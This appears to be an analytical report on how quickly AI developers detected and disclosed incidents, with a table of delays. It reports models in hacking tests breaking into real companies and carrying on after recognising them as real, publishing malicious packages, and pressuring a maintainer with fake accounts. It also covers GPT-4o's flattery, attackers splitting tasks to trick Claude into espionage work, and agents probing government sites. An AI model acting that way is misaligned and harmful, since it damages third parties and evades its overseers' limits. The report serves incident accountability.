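| GPT-4o's flattery | 2 | – | 0 | 2 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Claude's quality bugs | About 20 | Unknown | A few | About 25 |
| Espionage using Claude | Unknown | 10 or fewer | About 59 | Unknown |
| Meta's account recovery bug | 44 | 12 | Unknown | Unknown |
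| Fable 5 jailbreak | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Hugging Face break-in | 8 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Anthropic's three organisations | 85–114 | 3 | 6 | 91–120 |
| Meta's test intrusion | Unknown | Unknown | 5–10 | Unknown |
| Google's test intrusions | 57–91 | Unknown | 49–53 | 110–140 |
| Medicare portal | 54 | 29 | 43 | 97 |
| US government websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK institute's test of Mythos 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably under 35 |

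### Faults that users could see

OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. Users posted examples of the flattery over the weekend, and that Sunday Sam Altman wrote on X that recent updates had made the model too sycophantic and that fixes were on the way. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May, a week after the rollout. In the longer one, OpenAI explained that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the training signal that previously kept flattery in check.

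xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people publicly on X, so its faults are even harder to miss. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update accidentally brought back some old instructions. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. The next day it praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. xAI says it noticed that morning. It turned off Grok's replies in the afternoon, about 16 hours after the update, and announced that it was removing the posts. On 12 July it apologised, quoted the instructions responsible and gave the time of the change.

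Anthropic took much longer over three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for a different purpose. Two more followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the model skip the most likely next word. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the first bug far more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

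Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. Its own tests did not detect the decline, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company began investigating in late August, posted a notice about one of the bugs around the end of the month, and published a full account on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug appeared.

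Users could see all three faults, but the companies quickly explained only the blatant ones. One screenshot is enough to show that a chatbot praises Hitler, but showing that a model is slightly worse in one request out of 125 takes statistics, which the users who noticed didn't have. Dangerous faults can be just as intermittent. If a chatbot encouraged slightly more people to stop taking prescribed drugs, as in the earlier example, an explanation would probably come as slowly as Anthropic's did, rather than as quickly as xAI's.

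### Espionage through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and had divided their attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The company reported that the group went after about 30 targets and got into a few.

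Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. In that time it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It published its findings on 13 November, about 59 days after it detected the campaign.

The investigation took up only about a sixth of the time before Anthropic's announcement. Attributing an attack to a government takes longer than stopping it, and the authorities may have asked for time, but Anthropic did not say so in the announcement. The delay did the victims little harm, because they already knew about the attack. But unless Anthropic had warned them privately, a short notice in early October, without the attribution, would have let other developers and likely targets search their records for the same tactics about seven weeks earlier.

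The extra time did not prevent mistakes. Anthropic first wrote that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

### Anthropic's three organisations

The following summer's intrusions came from the developers' own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the clearest dates. Anthropic started searching its records for similar incidents on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found all three incidents by 24 July. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

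The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access. Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and Claude then used that company's passwords or keys. In the third case,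 an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic took 85 to 114 days to detect the earliest of these incidents. The incidents were rare, occurring in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the trouble usually began late in a test, after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring is also of limited use because a model taking a hacking test is supposed to look like an attacker. These are fair reasons why nobody noticed by reading logs, but they don't explain why neither company checked beforehand whether the test computers could reach the internet, which Anthropic concedes would have helped.

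The company acted quickly once it detected the intrusions. It could have telephoned the victims on the Friday instead of waiting until Monday, but the intruders were its own models and it had already stopped the tests. It was reasonable to publish before reaching the third organisation, because the company named none of the victims in the post and withheld most of the transcripts.

### Meta and Google, with the same contractor

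Irregular had run similar tests for other developers. Its spokesperson said it notified all the relevant companies in late July. Since Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July about its own incidents, Irregular presumably told the others between then and the end of the month.

Meta's case became public in the first week of August. Mann, citing unnamed sources, reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Fortune (2026) says that this was the first report and that Meta confirmed it afterwards, which would mean the case became public on Thursday 6 August. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the company's disclosure to 5 August. The office also asked when Meta had detected the intrusion and when it had told the victim, so Meta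 had evidently not made either date clear.

Google's case came out six weeks later. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding login details in a public collection of code in the other two. Google confirmed this on 18 September, and ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) attributes the disclosure to an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the company had "ensured the three entities were made aware" but did not say when, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

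These three cases are close to a natural experiment because the contractor was the same, the cause was largely the same, and the companies learned of it within about a week of one another. Anthropic published after 6 days, Meta after 5 to 10, and Google after 49 to 53. The difficulty of the investigation is unlikely to explain the gap.

Google could argue that its case was milder, because Gemini stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. The public had also known about the underlying problem since 30 July, so another example added less. Irregular similarly describes the later disclosures as "not materially separate incidents". But if the cause was already public and the contractor had fixed it, secrecy no longer protected anyone. Customers comparing models would also have wanted to know that Gemini could reach real companies, and that it stopped when it realised it had.

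Irregular published its own account only after its customers had made public statements, out of respect for their disclosure processes. Contractors that depend on a few large customers will usually do the same. As a result, the only organisation that knew about every case was the least likely to announce any of them. A developer can fix this with a contract that lets the contractor publish the number of affected customers, without their names, 30 days after notifying them.

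### OpenAI's agents on US government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company discovered this during its continuing review of its models' actions. The agents had taken public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and from the Census Bureau. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no use of the commission's passwords, no access to private data and no changes to the commission's systems.

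The news came from outside OpenAI as well. Mark (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents reached the Census Bureau, SEC and Education Department*, credits the *New York Times* with the first report. The research lab Transluce had been investigating independently and had given OpenAI some of its evidence. Transluce announced the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. The department found no sign of any effect.

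Five days later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published the details in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. The agents had tried a basic SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a website in the hope that it will run them. They had made another failed attempt on Library and Archives Canada. They had also probed websites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states, sometimes against the sites' rules. Cable and colleagues found no case of the agents obtaining private information, and Transluce could not clearly trace all of the activity to OpenAI.

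Most of this is minor by the four facts suggested earlier for grading an agent's conduct, and a few weeks' delay would do little harm. But Cable and colleagues worked from a Portuguese web archive and a public service for scanning web addresses, both of which the agents had used to fetch pages, so outsiders could find some of OpenAI's incidents without access to its logs. A company that delays publication in such a case risks someone else publishing first, as had already happened to OpenAI with the German website.

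OpenAI has explained why it handled that website differently from Hugging Face. According to SiliconANGLE, the company treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, which went through an established process and became public the next day. It regarded the activity on the German site as another example of misalignment, meaning unwanted behaviour by a model, which it had already described in its research. So although agents interfered with other people's websites in both cases, different teams handled them, and only one team had a procedure for telling the public.

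On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The disclosure about the government websites came nine days later. The framework should make such reports more regular, but OpenAI must have known about some of the behaviour in the first six for a while before publishing them.

### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

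In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The institute and Anthropic both published detailed reports in October, two to four months after the test. Some information about the test was probably public earlier, because Sabin links to Axios's 4 August coverage of further incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and the institute.

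The long report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, includes findings that a quick one could not have, because the institute replayed the scenario many times with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, though when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but more often said that they were being tested. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

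The institute's result matters to other developers because many of them might have assumed that a clearer prompt would solve the problem. After its own three incidents, Anthropic suggested that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. The two situations differ, but the institute's result casts some doubt on that suggestion. Experiments like these justify delaying the full account but not the first notice, and in this case the notice and the full account seem to have been separate.

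### Which kinds of finding waited longest

Companies explained obvious faults fastest. xAI took about four days from the event to a full explanation, and OpenAI took seven for GPT-4o. Anthropic's account of its three organisations came at least 91 days after the earliest event. The times are nearly the same when measured from detection. xAI took four days, OpenAI five, and Anthropic six, though Anthropic's report was longer and more technical.

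The intrusions took longest to detect, at about 55 days for Medicare, 57 to 91 for Google and 85 to 114 for Anthropic. The Hugging Face intrusion was detected after only eight days, and even then the victim noticed it first. In the other cases, outsiders were unlikely to complain because most victims had seen nothing, and the developers weren't looking for intrusions.

Misuse is the hardest kind to judge because only the espionage campaign has usable dates. An investigation delayed its publication, but so did many other things.

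For ten cases, the time between detection and the first public notice, from the company or an authority, is known at least roughly. Seven notices came within ten days, and the other three took more than six weeks. The fast and slow cases differ more in whether outsiders already knew something than in the kind of finding. Among the fast cases, users had seen GPT-4o's and Grok's faults, Hugging Face had announced its break-in, officials had ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, and reporters had apparently found out about Meta's case. In the three slow cases, the company could keep the matter to itself or tell only victims and authorities.

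The case involving Anthropic and three organisations is the only one in which a company published within days when almost nobody outside it knew. Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to publish, since it could point out in its post that Claude, unlike OpenAI's models, had not broken out of a closed environment. The disclosure is just as useful either way, but companies may be slower to publish when the comparison is less flattering.

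The tables omit errors in earlier safety claims for lack of dates. The one good example, the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, fits the pattern because the gap ended in April 2026 and the company disclosed it in August.

### Why the sample is misleading

Thirteen cases are too few for reliable averages, and they are not independent. At least five of the intrusions were discovered because Hugging Face's security team caught an intruder on 13 July. That detection led to OpenAI's statement, which prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic's search then led Irregular to warn Meta and Google. OpenAI's search after the Hugging Face break-in also found the Medicare breach.

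The detection delays depend on luck. Anthropic found its April incident in July because Hugging Face happened to be attacked that month. If the attack had come in October, Anthropic would probably have taken six months to find the incident with the same monitoring. The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic's monitoring was worse than OpenAI's.

The companies also choose which date counts as detection. Expert testers had found GPT-4o slightly off before its release, so OpenAI could be said to have detected the model's flattery by then. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI counts from the unusual activity of 19 July. Under the day-zero rule proposed earlier, the count would have started by 5 July, and OpenAI's time to disclosure would be 16 days instead of two.

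Finally, the tables leave out incidents that no one has found or disclosed. The delays for undetected incidents are still growing, so the true delays are probably longer than the tables suggest. Companies may also have handled the disclosed cases better than the rest. If California's allegations against OpenAI are right, about two thirds of incidents could be missing.

### Against the deadlines of software and medicine

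The fastest AI disclosures compare well with those in software security and drug safety. Google's and Anthropic's policies give software makers seven days to deal with a flaw that attackers are already using. OpenAI published two days after detecting the activity behind the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic published its three incidents after six days. US drug companies have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected case to the regulator. OpenAI told its victims within one day and Anthropic within three. Even the victims of the espionage campaign heard within ten days.

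The slow cases far exceeded the same limits. OpenAI emailed Services Australia after 29 days, almost twice the time drug companies are allowed, and Google took 49 to 53 days, at least seven times the limit for an exploited flaw. The 90 days that software makers have normally had for an ordinary flaw don't justify such delays, because that time is for writing a repair while the flaw is secret, and Irregular had already switched off the faulty test.

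The comparison also makes the AI companies look better than they should in one respect. A drug company reports every qualifying case to an authority that can combine it with other companies' cases. Anthropic, Meta and Google each dealt with a problem at the same contractor, but only the contractor could see the pattern.

Meta came closer to the medical standard in a less dramatic incident. Between 17 April and 31 May 2026, a bug in Instagram's account recovery system may have let strangers reset people's passwords and get into their accounts, according to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026). The file Meta sent to the state of Maine has "AI Support Tool Incident" in its name. Meta discovered the bug on 31 May and dated its notice to users 12 June. The filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026) gives 19 June as the date of notification, so some users may have heard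 a week later than others. Both dates are within the 30 days that California allows.

Meta's password bug affected 20,225 people and attracted much less attention than the intrusions, but outsiders know its timeline to the day because Meta reported it on Maine's form. Companies use the form to report when a breach occurred, when they discovered it and when they told the people affected. A senator had to write to ask for this information about the model that broke into another company.
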